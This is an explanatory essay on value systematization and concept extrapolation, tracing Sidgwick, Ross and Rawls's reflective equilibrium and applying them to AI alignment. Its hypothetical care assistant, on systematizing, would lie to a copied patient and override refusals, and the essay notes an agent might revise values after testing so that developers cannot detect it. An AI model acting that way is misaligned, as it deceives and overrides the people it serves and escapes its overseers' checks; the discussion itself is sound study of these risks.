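# Value systematization and concept extrapolation: two models of how reflective agents revise their values

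## What it means for an agent to revise its own values

Value systematization and concept extrapolation are two accounts of how an agent changes its values when it thinks about them. Both names come from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue goals people would endorse, but people do this too. A person grows up with a loose collection of commitments, such as telling the truth and looking after relatives, and later runs into a case that these commitments do not settle. The person may then look for a more general principle behind the commitments and follow it, or may keep the commitments and work out what they require in the new case. An AI system that can reason about its own aims could face the same choice, and its choice may determine what it does in situations its developers never tested.

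On the systematization account, the agent replaces its values with a simpler value that has a wider scope. It comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of the simpler one, and then cares about the simpler one itself. Ngo introduced the term in *Value systematization* (2023) and gave utilitarianism as the clearest human example. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare.

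On the extrapolation account, the agent keeps its concepts. When a concept's old definition gives no clear answer, the agent works out which extension best fits the cases it is sure of. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, define this as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from one context and extend it safely to a more general one. They want AI systems to have this ability, and a collection of forum posts, also titled *Concept Extrapolation*, describes it as a skill that humans already have to some extent. The two accounts do not cover every possible change of values, and one agent might revise its values in both ways at different times.

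### Values, means and reflection

Here, a value is something an agent cares about for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the contrast by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that may be good because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is "it just is", and the thing being asked about has intrinsic value. Everything earlier in the chain is good because of something later in it. The encyclopedia entry is about what is actually good rather than what an agent cares about, but the same test works for an agent's values if we ask why the agent wants something and repeat the question until there is no further reason.

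An agent can value the same thing both for its own sake and as a means to something else. A nurse may care about honesty in itself and also rely on it because patients who trust the staff describe their symptoms more fully. A colleague who values honesty only for those fuller descriptions will behave the same way until a lie would be harmless and useful.

Researchers studying the values of AI systems mostly have to start from behavior. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI value as any normative consideration that guides how a model reasons about or settles on a response. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, used a language model to label the values in 308,210 conversations that people had with the company's assistant, Claude, in February 2025. They found 3,307 distinct values, many of them tied to a setting, such as "patient autonomy" in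 healthcare and "healthy boundaries", which appeared mostly in relationship advice. Both accounts assume an agent that starts out roughly like this, with many values bound to particular contexts. The labels do not show whether Claude treats patient autonomy as an end or as a means to being helpful. The researchers also grouped the values under five broad headings, but they did so with a clustering algorithm and some editing by hand, so the headings are not evidence that Claude has systematized its values.

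A reflective agent can examine its own values and change them, or change how it applies them. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, traces this in humans to the ability to step back from one's own mind. Someone who notices a desire can approve of it and accept it as a motive, or reject it and try to keep it from having any effect. The desire alone does not give the person a reason to act. Frankfurt distinguishes this ability from intelligence, since an insect can adjust its movements to dodge a swatting hand without deliberating. Frankfurt describes reflection in terms of consciousness and thinks it is probably unique to humans. For AI systems, the definition need not require consciousness, only that a system can represent its own values, assess them, and reason or act differently as a result.

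An agent needs some standard to assess its values. Such a standard is a meta-value, or a value about what one's values should be like. One meta-value is simplicity. Another is conservatism, the weight an agent gives to keeping its existing values and goals. An agent that prizes simplicity and isn't very conservative will readily replace old values with new ones, while a very conservative agent will tolerate having many values that don't fit together neatly.

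An agent's ontology is the set of things and features it uses to model the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) points out that a goal may refer to items in the agent's ontology, so the goal may no longer be well defined if the agent replaces that ontology. For example, a hospital's ontology contains patients, each with one body and one mind, and any value about patients assumes this.

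### The care assistant and the copied patient

Suppose an AI care assistant has worked in an ordinary hospital for some years and has learned four values: do not lie to patients, relieve pain, respect refusals, and keep promises to families. It cares about each for its own sake. The values sometimes conflict, but the staff have taught it how to handle the common cases. For instance, if a patient in pain refuses morphine, the assistant does not give it.

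Then the hospital admits Marta and runs two copies of her mind on its computers while her body lies under anesthetic. Both copies remember being Marta, and neither has a better claim to her body. Before she was copied, Marta refused an operation that would end her chronic pain but might damage her memory. After a week apart, one copy still refuses and the other asks for the operation. The assistant has promised Marta's brother that nobody will operate on her against her will. The copy that wants the operation anxiously asks whether the other has agreed yet. It has not, but a false "yes" would comfort the copy that asked.

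A systematizing assistant starts from what its four values have in common. Lies, pain, overridden refusals and broken promises all tend to leave people worse off. The assistant therefore adopts a single principle, "promote the wellbeing of everyone affected", which reproduces nearly every verdict the four values gave and also covers conflicts among them. It now decides Marta's case by estimating how much pain the operation would prevent, how likely the memory damage is, and how much distress the unwilling copy would feel. If the balance favors operating, the assistant recommends it, and the refusal matters only for its effects. Honesty also becomes a means to wellbeing, so the assistant will falsely tell the anxious copy that the other has agreed, as long as the comfort outweighs the harm that might follow if the lie came out.

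An extrapolating assistant asks what counts as a refusal when two copies disagree. In every case it learned from, the one who said no was also the one who owned the body and would live with the result, and nobody else fitted that description. Now two minds fit it. The assistant can list some readings:

- either copy's "no" is enough to block an operation on the body they share;
- Marta's refusal from before the copying stands until both copies withdraw it;
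- each copy can refuse only what happens to that copy, so neither can decide for the body.

It then checks these readings against cases it is confident about. A patient who refuses surgery and later loses consciousness has still refused, which favors letting the earlier refusal stand. But patients may also change their minds on the morning of an operation, so the earlier refusal cannot be permanent, and it is unclear whether one copy's change of mind is enough to reverse it. If more than one reading fits these cases, the assistant can ask the staff, or look for a course that is acceptable on all of them, such as postponing the surgery and treating the pain another way. It has to reinterpret the promise to the brother in the same way, because the promise depends on what "her will" now means. It can answer the question about the other copy truthfully without reinterpreting anything, because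 a false "yes" is still a lie when minds can be copied.

In practice, neither procedure would be this clean. Wellbeing is only one of the principles that could cover the four values. "Respect people's choices" would account for refusals more directly, though it accounts for pain less well. An assistant that looks for what all refusals have in common is also already generalizing, as the systematizer does, though to a smaller degree. The difference is that the extrapolating assistant still cares about refusals for their own sake once it has finished, while the systematizing assistant does not.

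### Simple, broad, unbounded and maximized goals

A goal is an outcome or quantity that an agent works toward. It can be simple, broadly scoped, unbounded or maximized, and these are four separate properties. An agent with one simple goal therefore doesn't necessarily pursue it everywhere and without limit.

A goal is simple if the agent can describe it briefly in concepts it already has, so simplicity depends on the agent's ontology. For example, "keep the patient's blood pressure normal" is a short goal for an agent that has the concept of blood pressure, but a very long one for an agent that has to describe blood pressure in terms of molecules.

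Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a goal broadly scoped if it applies to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. They suggest that simpler goals may also tend to be broader, because restrictions take extra description. For example, "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English". This is only a tendency, since a goal like "keep this room at 21 degrees until midnight" is both simple and narrow.

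A goal is unbounded if more of the thing is always better, and bounded if there is a level or range beyond which more stops helping. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) builds small simulated environments around this contrast. One contains a quantity with a target value, like body temperature. The agent receives no penalty while the quantity stays within 10 units of the target. Outside that band, it loses ten points for every unit of distance from the target in either direction. Another environment has two running totals with logarithmic rewards, so each added unit brings a smaller reward than the one before. Under the paper's formula, adding one unit to a total of 110 brings about 0.91 points, and adding one to a total of 1,000 would bring about 0.10. The goal is still unbounded because the gain never reaches zero.

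Maximizing is a way of choosing, and so belongs to the agent more than to the goal. The standard definition of a rational agent in economics and computer science includes it. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets it out, such an agent acts as though it had probabilities for outcomes and numerical utilities for them, and takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

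EU(*a*) = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome)

The same paper adds that real agents can do this only approximately, and that agency in general involves more than maximizing. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that have a goal but aim for a range of scores instead of the maximum. If there is a single score, the agent aims for an interval within the range of expected totals it can achieve. A satisficer, which accepts anything above a threshold, is the special case in which that interval extends up to the maximum. A satisficer may therefore still maximize, while an agent whose interval ends lower must stay below the maximum.

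A maximizer can pursue even a bounded goal without limit. An assistant that maximizes the chance of keeping a patient's blood pressure in the normal range will prefer a 99.99 percent chance to a 99.9 percent chance, so it can go on adding monitors and backup staff indefinitely. A broad goal can have a similar effect, because an assistant trying to end all pain everywhere would never finish, whereas one trying to end a single patient's pain tonight could. The combinations below show how far the four properties can vary independently.

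| Goal, and how the agent pursues it | Simple | Broad | Unbounded | Maximized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep this room at 21 degrees until midnight, by any plan that will probably work | yes | no | no | no |
| Keep this room at 21 degrees until midnight, always by the plan most likely to work | yes | no | no | yes |
| Comply with the consent law of whatever country a patient is in, by any lawful plan | no | yes | no | no |
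| Raise wellbeing everywhere, the more the better, but settle for a modest gain each year | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Raise wellbeing everywhere, the more the better, always by the highest-scoring plan | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Fears about AI systems with simple goals usually concern the case in the bottom row of the table. Showing that reflection makes an agent's values simpler establishes only one of the four "yes" entries in that row, and the other three need further arguments.

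### Why the question matters for AI

Developers judge an AI system largely by how it behaves in situations they can set up, but two different goals can produce the same behavior in all of those situations. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed a key for each. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still collected keys competently, even though most of them had no box to open. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

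In that experiment training had never separated the two goals. The same thing can happen in another way with an agent that can revise its values, because it might have the intended values when its developers test it and change them afterwards. Testing it again may not reveal the change. On an ordinary ward the systematizing care assistant still tells patients the truth, respects their refusals and keeps its promises, since doing otherwise nearly always makes someone worse off. It acts differently only when a lie would do more good than harm, or in a case like Marta's. If its new value is broad as well as simple, there may be many such cases, including some unrelated to hospital care.

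The change could be for the better. An assistant that cares about wellbeing in general might notice suffering that the ward's rules overlook, while an extrapolating assistant might settle on a bad reading of "refusal" and apply it to every copied patient it meets. People would want to know which kind of agent they had before an unfamiliar case came up, but they can't learn this from good conduct on the ward. They would need observations that one account predicts and the other does not.

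## Whether moral judgments can be compressed as science compresses observations, from Sidgwick and Ross onward

Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that ethics aims to "systematise and free from error" the beliefs most people already have about right conduct. He thought this work leads to one principle behind nearly everything that ordinary morality requires. Ross started from the same sort of beliefs in *The Right and the Good* (1930) but ended with a list of separate duties. The two disagreed about how much of what people believe a theory may give up for simplicity, and an agent that systematizes its values faces the same question.

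### Sidgwick's single principle

Sidgwick tested ordinary moral rules, such as telling the truth and acting justly, against four conditions. A first principle must have clear and precise terms, still seem self-evident after careful reflection, be consistent with the person's other principles, and not be rejected by people whose judgment is no worse. He found that the ordinary rules seem self-evident and win general agreement only while they are vague. Almost everyone agrees that people should tell the truth, but they disagree about when a lie is acceptable, and a rule that lists all the exceptions no longer looks self-evident. The rules also conflict with one another, so people need something else to decide between them.

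Sidgwick proposed that the further principle is to aim at the general happiness. It supports the ordinary rules in most cases and accounts for exceptions that people already accept. For example, people admire candor but don't expect it of a diplomat with secrets to keep, and they expect more courage of a soldier than of a priest. Sidgwick observed that when two people interpret a rule differently, each tends to defend their own interpretation by arguing that it is useful.

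Sidgwick called this hypothesis "Unconscious Utilitarianism". He didn't think people had originally worked out their moral rules by calculating effects on happiness. As far as he could tell, people further back in history were less aware of any connection between the rules and happiness, so he described utilitarianism as "the adult and not the germinal form of Morality".

Sidgwick wanted the principle to correct ordinary morality as well as explain it. He pointed out that adopting the principle would make no practical difference if the two agreed in every case. But he thought the correction had limits, since philosophers who flagrantly contradict common opinion can expect others to reject their method. When a moral code did not fit the principle, he often explained that people had exaggerated a useful sentiment, extended it by a bad analogy, or kept it after it stopped being useful. With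 so many explanations available, it is hard to think of a moral code that would have counted against his view.

The argument works only on someone who already accepts ordinary morality. Sidgwick admitted that he could not persuade an egoist who claims only that he ought to take his own happiness as his ultimate end. He could make progress only if the egoist also said that this happiness was good from the point of view of the universe, because then anyone else's equal happiness would be just as good. Two agents could therefore reason equally carefully and reach different simple principles because they began with different commitments.

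Scholars also disagree about what Sidgwick meant to prove by showing that utilitarianism fits ordinary morality. Skelton (2010) explains in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* that John Rawls thought Sidgwick justified utilitarianism by showing that it coheres with common-sense morality better than its rivals do, a version of what Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Peter Singer thought Sidgwick relied on self-evident axioms instead. If Singer is right, a principle that summarizes ordinary morality well still needs some other support.

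### Ross's list of duties

Ross's main target was G. E. Moore's theory that the right act is always the one that produces the most good, whether that good is pleasure, knowledge or something else. Ross objected that, on this theory, the only morally important fact about other people is that one's actions might benefit them. But another person may also be a friend, a creditor or someone one has made a promise to, and each of these relations creates a duty of its own. Ross called these prima facie duties, meaning that an act of the relevant kind, such as keeping a promise, would be a duty if nothing else of moral importance were involved. His provisional list contains fidelity (keeping promises and not lying), reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not harming others.

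Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else, and the other consequences would be equally good. Under Moore's theory, one must break the promise. Ross thought that people would reject this conclusion on reflection, and that only a much larger gain could justify breaking the promise.

A utilitarian may reply that the other consequences are never equal, because broken promises weaken people's trust in promises. Suppose keeping this promise adds *x* units of good through greater trust and breaking it removes *y*. Ross answered that we can then raise the immediate benefit of breaking it to 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*, where *z* is as small as we like. After subtracting the lost trust, breaking the promise produces 1,000 + *x* + *z* and keeping it produces 1,000 + *x*. The utilitarian must again favor breaking it,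 even though the gain is only *z*. Ross also imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it would not weaken anyone's trust in promises, but he thought the duty to keep it would remain.

Ross held that it is "more important that our theory fit the facts than that it be ...". He saw no reason to assume in advance that all duties have the same basis. He did simplify where he thought reflection supported it, and brought beneficence, self-improvement and justice under a general principle of producing as much good as possible, which reduces his list of seven duties to five. But he reported that he had genuinely tried to stop believing that promises bind in their own right, and could not. Sidgwick and Ross were both highly reflective, yet they reached different conclusions.

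Ross's approach weakens one of Sidgwick's objections to ordinary rules. If "keep promises" and "relieve distress" are prima facie duties, they can favor different acts without contradicting each other. Hooker (2000), in *Sidgwick and Common–Sense Morality*, likewise finds common-sense morality more appealing when its principles identify considerations for or against an act that don't settle the matter alone.

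Ross compared prima facie duties to the forces on a body, which jointly determine how it moves, but he had no rule for weighing duties like the one physicists have for adding forces. When duties conflict, he thought, people can only study the situation and form a fallible opinion about which is more pressing. He added that Moore's theory has the same problem when someone has to weigh knowledge against pleasure.

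### Two hundred verdicts

We can make the disagreement more precise by treating a moral theory as a way of compressing verdicts. Suppose the hospital care assistant has learned 200 yes-or-no verdicts about whether an act is acceptable, with about as many yeses as noes. Listing them takes 200 bits, one for each verdict. Suppose it can also choose among 64 general principles to adopt. Naming one takes 6 bits, since 2⁶ = 64.

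Say the best of these is "promote the wellbeing of everyone affected", which gets 85 percent of the verdicts right. The assistant can then store the principle together with a record of where it fails. Because failures are less common than successes, an efficient code needs less than one bit per case to record which is which:

−0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 0.15 log₂ 0.15 ≈ 0.61 bits

For 200 cases this comes to about 122 bits, or 128 with the principle included. The assistant has saved 72 bits without changing its values, since it can still recover every verdict. If it drops the exceptions, as an agent that systematizes its values does, it needs only 6 bits but reverses 30 verdicts.

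Now suppose that a list of five duties, with rough guidance on how to weigh them, takes 40 bits to state and gets 95 percent of the verdicts right. These numbers are invented to illustrate what Sidgwick and Ross disagree about.

| What the assistant stores | Bits for principles | Bits for individual verdicts | Total bits | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 verdicts | 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
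| Wellbeing principle and its exceptions | 6 | 122 | 128 | 0 |
| Wellbeing principle alone | 6 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Five duties and their exceptions | 40 | 57 | 97 | 0 |
| Five duties alone | 40 | 0 | 40 | 10 |

An assistant looking for the shortest complete record would choose the five duties, because they leave few exceptions. It would choose the wellbeing principle only if it cared more about a short principle than about keeping its verdicts. So even if intelligent agents compress what they know, as some later writers on AI argue, they need not end up with a single principle.

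The result also depends on how many verdicts there are. If the assistant had only 20, with the same success rates, the wellbeing principle and its exceptions would take about 18 bits. The duties and their exceptions would take about 46, more than listing the verdicts would. The duties give the shorter description only once there are a little over 100 verdicts. An agent with little moral experience therefore has more reason to settle for a simple principle than an agent with a lot.

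The 6 bits also assume that the assistant's ontology already includes wellbeing. If it did not, another principle might be the shortest.

### Unification, prediction and noise

Scientists compress observations too. An astronomer can replace a long table of planetary positions with a few equations, which also explain why different planets move as they do and predict positions nobody has observed yet. Ngo used examples from the history of science when introducing value systematization.

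Moral principles can do something similar. Sidgwick's principle offers a single explanation for both the general rule against deception and the diplomat's exemption from it. As for prediction, *Moral Overfitting* (Powers 2025) describes much of ethics as building models that predict what is right from descriptive facts about a case. For example, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. A model on which the right act is the one with the best foreseeable results predicts that the bystander should divert it. Powers distinguishes such models from moral laws, which help make acts right or wrong. A model only helps people find out which acts are right, so it can be useful even if it oversimplifies.

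Scientists also expect some of their data to be wrong. If they bend a curve to pass through every point, they overfit, meaning that the curve fits the errors too and predicts new points badly. Hanson (2002), in *Why health is not special*, applied the idea to ethics, arguing that the more error we expect in our moral intuitions, the simpler and less dependent on context our principles should be. Hanson thought this might lead all the way to something like utilitarianism, though it need not.

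Moral judgments certainly contain some error. Sidgwick noted that people's judgments about particular cases do not always seem certain to them on reflection. Hanson's blog post *Minimal Morality* adds that moral intuitions vary between cultures and depend heavily on how a situation is described. It argues that even if we expected very large errors, we could still conclude that it is usually good for people to get what they want, as when someone picks up a dropped pencil. One reader doubted that a moral principle should rest on cases like the pencil, which do not seem to be moral cases.

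The error rate in the care assistant's 200 verdicts limits how many exceptions it can reasonably dismiss. If about 15 percent of the verdicts were mistakes, even a perfect principle would conflict with about 30 of them. If only 5 percent were mistakes, a principle that conflicted with 30 would be wrong in at least 20 cases.

It also matters which verdicts the principle fails to match. Random mistakes should be scattered across many kinds of case. If nearly all 30 exceptions concerned promises, the principle might be leaving out something important, as Ross believed. But the assistant might also have learned about promises from people who shared a prejudice, and we couldn't tell from the pattern alone which explanation was correct.

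Powers uses Kant to show how a prejudice can get into a theory. Kant's principle that we must treat people as ends, and never merely as means, applies to everyone, yet Kant believed that husbands were superior to wives. Powers doesn't claim to know how Kant reached this view, but suggests we can see it as an extra clause that fits the theory to what people around Kant considered normal. Someone more reluctant to add clauses might have kept the general principle and doubted the judgment about marriage. That seems right in Kant's case, but the same reluctance would lead a utilitarian to dismiss Ross's judgment about promises, so we need some other way to decide which judgments are mistaken.

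### Checking a theory without new observations

A scientist who discards a temperature reading as an error can check by taking another reading with a different thermometer. Ross pointed out that ethics has no equivalent check. Natural scientists can appeal from opinions about the world to sense-experience, but moral theorists can only compare some convictions with others that hold up better on reflection. Powers makes a similar point about weather forecasts. If a model predicts clouds and the sky is clear, the forecaster can see that something is wrong, but it is much less obvious when a model gives the wrong answer to a trolley problem.

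Another common check is to build a model from part of the data and test it on the rest. Powers doubts that this would work well in ethics, because it is unclear which judgments to hold back and whether we have enough good ones to spare. If the care assistant held back 50 of its verdicts to test its principle, it would learn only whether the principle predicts what the assistant thinks. If its teachers had the same blind spot throughout, the principle could predict all 50 verdicts and still be wrong.

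Powers would use simplicity only to break ties, and recommends choosing more carefully which cases we fit our theories to. The philosopher Frances Kamm describes a case in which a tractor also threatens the five people on the track, and diverting the trolley makes it hit someone whose body stops the tractor. Powers suggests that a model of when to harm one person to save many may not need to account for a case like this. That is reasonable advice about which cases to learn from, but it is less helpful to an agent that faces a strange case, as the assistant does with Marta's two copies, because the agent still has to act.

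Several theories may also fit equally well. Two principles could each match 170 of the assistant's 200 verdicts and disagree with each other on as many as 60, if they fail in different cases. They could also match the same 170 and disagree only in situations the assistant has never met. Scientists have this problem too, but they can often find an observation that separates the theories. In ethics, people tend to disagree about the cases that separate theories. Powers notes that our best moral models generally agree on easy cases but may differ on whether to harm one person to save many.

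### What a realist and an anti-realist can make of the exceptions

Moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, can take the comparison with science fairly literally. Powers assumes realism for simplicity. For a realist, some of the 30 exceptions may be false, and the assistant would get closer to the truth by dropping those. But realism alone gives no reason to prefer a simple theory. The realist also has to believe that the moral facts are simple, or that our judgments contain enough errors to make a simple theory the safer guess. Ross was a realist who believed neither. He considered our main convictions about duty to be knowledge, so he would reject a theory that contradicted them.

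An anti-realist denies that there are such facts, and so has more trouble with the idea of noise. A reader of Hanson's post objected that if no answer is objectively right, our intuitions can't really be in error. In *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, Carlsmith (2023) asks why, in that case, philosophers should behave like scientists fitting curves to data. Carlsmith's best guess is that ethics is a very general form of deciding what to do. On this view, an agent that drops the 30 exceptions may just have decided to stop caring about whatever made those cases different, without having learned anything about them.

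An anti-realist can still regard some verdicts as mistakes. The assistant may have misunderstood the facts of a case, or favored one patient over another in a way it disapproves of. It would withdraw such a verdict once it noticed the problem, so it can treat the verdict as noise by its own standards. But suppose it has checked the facts, thought carefully, and still cares about keeping a promise that does nobody any good. An anti-realist has no grounds for calling this an error merely because the wellbeing principle implies the opposite.

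Carlsmith has considered two reasons why an anti-realist might still systematize, and in a later essay gives both a possible role but finds them incomplete. One is a brute preference for being systematic, which some agents may have and others lack. The other is the danger of being "money-pumped": an agent with inconsistent preferences may accept a series of trades, each of which looks good to it, and end up with less than it started with. This second reason applies even to agents that don't like simplicity, but it only supports consistency, and consistent preferences can be extremely complicated. The care assistant could keep all 200 verdicts and still be safe from such trades, as long as it could fit them into one consistent ranking of its options.

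## Reflective equilibrium as a mixture of both methods, 1951 to the present

Sidgwick let a general principle overrule ordinary moral beliefs, while Ross rejected a principle that contradicted beliefs he could not give up. A philosopher can also do both, adjusting principles and judgments to each other until they agree. John Rawls named this state reflective equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the search for it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. An agent that uses the method may systematize some of its values and extend others to new cases. How much it does of each depends on how it weighs simplicity against keeping its old judgments, and the method does not specify how to weigh them.

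### From explication to mutual adjustment

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, proposed to find principles of justice by studying the judgments of competent people. A competent judge has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts, is willing to reconsider, and can imagine other people's interests as if those interests were the judge's own. Rawls used only these people's "considered judgments". For a judgment to count, the judge must have nothing to gain or lose from the decision, must have looked into the case carefully, and must feel certain. Other competent judges must also decide similar cases the same way. The case must be real and preferably ordinary. The judge must not decide it by consciously applying an ethical principle, because people could then test a principle against judgments they had used it to reach.

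The next task is to find an "explication", a set of principles that would give the same verdicts when applied to the same cases. Other things being equal, Rawls preferred fewer principles, since a separate principle for every case would achieve nothing. So far this is compression, as with the care assistant's 200 verdicts. But Rawls also wanted the principles to settle new and disputed cases in a way that competent judges would accept, and he wanted judges to sometimes conclude from the principles that an earlier judgment was wrong. For example, people often blame someone for a character trait that the person could not have changed by choosing to. When reminded of the rule against blaming people for such traits, they frequently withdraw the judgment. Rawls thought it desirable to find a bias or false belief that explained the original mistake, but he did not require it.

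Rawls compared ethics to inductive logic, the study of how evidence supports conclusions. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman described inductive logic as adjusting rules and inferences to each other. We amend a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. A gambler who expects tails after five heads should reject that inference on learning that the tosses are independent. But someone whose rule is that whatever has always happened will keep happening should amend it, because it implies that a person who has woken up every morning so far will never die.

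In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls cited Goodman's account as a parallel to his own. He began from convictions, for example that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. He called these provisional fixed points, which a theory of justice has to fit, although even they may change. People are much less sure how a society should distribute wealth and authority, and they want principles to guide them there. Rawls therefore asked whether his principles "match our considered convictions of justice or extend them in an acceptable way".

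### Which steps systematize and which extend concepts

The care assistant could use the method as follows.

1. It collects its considered judgments, leaving out verdicts it reached in a hurry or feels unsure about.
2. It proposes a principle that covers many of them, such as "promote the wellbeing of everyone affected".
3. It looks for conflicts. The principle favors telling Marta's anxious copy a comforting lie, and the assistant has always judged such lies to be wrong.
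4. It revises the principle or the judgment.
5. It considers whether its background theories, for instance about what makes someone the same person over time, support the result.

The assistant starts to systematize in the second step. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe people who use the method as trying to systematize their initial views "in terms of a theory or a few principles". But how the assistant's values change depends mostly on the fourth step. If it withdraws its judgment about comforting lies, the simple principle replaces part of what it valued. If it instead changes the principle to "promote wellbeing, but do not lie to patients", it keeps honesty and accepts a more complicated theory.

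The assistant also has to decide cases that its judgments leave open, such as whose refusal counts when Marta's copies disagree. It could apply the wellbeing principle, or it could start from clear cases of refusal and work out which reading of "refusal" fits them best. Both methods extend its judgments to something new, but only the second is concept extrapolation. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* treats the search for reflective equilibrium as one way to extend concepts to unfamiliar cases, and notes that philosophers may still disagree about how to harmonize their views.

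An agent can reach equilibrium without systematizing its values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes judgments, which express an agent's moral outlook, from principles, which are candidate descriptions of that outlook. The assistant could use the wellbeing principle as a description while still caring about honesty for its own sake. The entry also discusses a version without principles, in which an agent's judgments only have to agree with one another. On this version, a utilitarian with one very general judgment and someone with thousands of particular judgments could both be in equilibrium.

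Critics have objected to the first step because bad initial judgments may produce bad principles. Richard Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think that a person's confidence in a moral belief makes it credible. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pointed out that if someone confidently judged that we ought to kill people at random, this would pass Rawls's test for a considered judgment. Defenders reply that the later steps can remove such a judgment, and that we would need to rely on other moral and epistemic views to exclude it in advance. They also compare the person who holds it to a committed creationist who follows scientific procedure and still reaches unreasonable conclusions.

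This reply works best when the bad judgment is isolated, because the assistant's other judgments and its knowledge of medicine may then expose the mistake. They are much less likely to expose a prejudice that all its teachers shared. A strict test at the start can also do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels a weak attraction to equality and liberty. If that person had to discard every judgment made without confidence, they would lose the judgments that might have led them to a better view.

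### What background theories add

Rawls distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. To reach the narrow kind, a person considers only principles that already fit their judgments fairly well and resolves minor discrepancies. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes narrow equilibrium as a set of judgments together with principles that systematize them parsimoniously. To reach the wide kind, the person considers every principle they could plausibly come to accept, along with all the philosophical arguments for each one. Rawls thought this process could radically change someone's sense of justice. He doubted that anyone could complete it, and settled for comparing his own theory with a few familiar alternatives.

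Norman Daniels developed the wide version in a 1979 paper that he reprinted in *Justice and Justification* (1996). He hoped it would make moral disagreements easier to resolve, and wanted to answer the charge that reflective equilibrium just makes people's intuitions look respectable. On Daniels's account, an agent looks for coherence among its considered judgments, its principles, and background theories, such as theories of what a person is or what role morality plays in society. The background theories must support the principles on grounds partly independent of the judgments the principles were meant to fit, because otherwise the agent counts the same evidence twice.

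Suppose the assistant wants Marta's original refusal to stand, and adopts the theory that a copy who changes her mind is no longer Marta. If it has no other reason to believe the theory, the theory adds no support for its verdict. The theory does add support if it also makes sense of memory loss, brain injury and ordinary changes of mind. It would also help the assistant extrapolate, because a theory of personal identity bears directly on which refusals count as Marta's.

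Other background theories make it easier to systematize. Most people object less to diverting the runaway trolley than to pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Brain scans show more activity in areas associated with emotion when people think about the footbridge. Peter Singer argues that our ancestors evolved to react strongly to killing someone at close quarters, and that this has no moral relevance. Anyone who accepts this can drop the judgment about the footbridge, which removes one obstacle to a simple principle of saving the most lives.

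Singer used the argument to criticize reflective equilibrium for relying on such judgments, but defenders can treat it as one more background theory. They can reply the same way when people's judgments vary with the order or wording of examples, since someone who knows about the problem can try to compensate. Compensating may be difficult, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) in which professional philosophers showed order and framing effects, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topics reduced them.

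Critics complain that the method can absorb almost any objection. Singer calls wide reflective equilibrium "close to vacuous", and Joseph Raz thinks it just sends us back to ordinary philosophical argument. T. M. Scanlon largely accepts the charge of emptiness but replies that the method still forbids declaring a class of judgments justified before reflection begins, or refusing to consider a class of judgments at all. That is a reasonable defense of a way of doing philosophy, but it gives little help in predicting an agent's values. If we know only that the assistant seeks wide reflective equilibrium, we cannot tell whether it will lie to the anxious copy.

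### Scoring a state of reflection

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a procedure a computer can run. Their agent has a fixed pool of sentences, each paired with its negation, and knows which sentences follow from which. Its commitments are the sentences it accepts, and its theory is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. The procedure models narrow reflective equilibrium, although the arguments that link the sentences can assume background theories. The researchers measure three things, each with a maximum score of 1.

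- Account is how well the theory and the commitments match. The agent incurs a penalty of 1 for each commitment that its theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory that it has not yet accepted. If these penalties add up to *D* and the pool has *N* pairs of sentences, account is 1 − (*D*/*N*)².
- Systematicity depends on the number of principles, *p*, and the number of sentences the theory implies, *c*, including the principles themselves. It is 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)², so the agent scores better with few principles that imply a lot.
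- Faithfulness measures how much the agent has kept of its starting commitments. If it has dropped or reversed *L* of them, faithfulness is 1 − (*L*/*N*)². It loses nothing by adding new commitments.

The overall score is a weighted sum in which the weights add up to 1:

*Z* = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

The agent first chooses the theory that scores best given its commitments, then the commitments that score best given its theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. This process always ends, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many possible states. The weights on systematicity and faithfulness correspond roughly to two meta-values, simplicity and conservatism. The main difference is that faithfulness is always relative to the agent's starting commitments, even if the agent has since accepted different ones.

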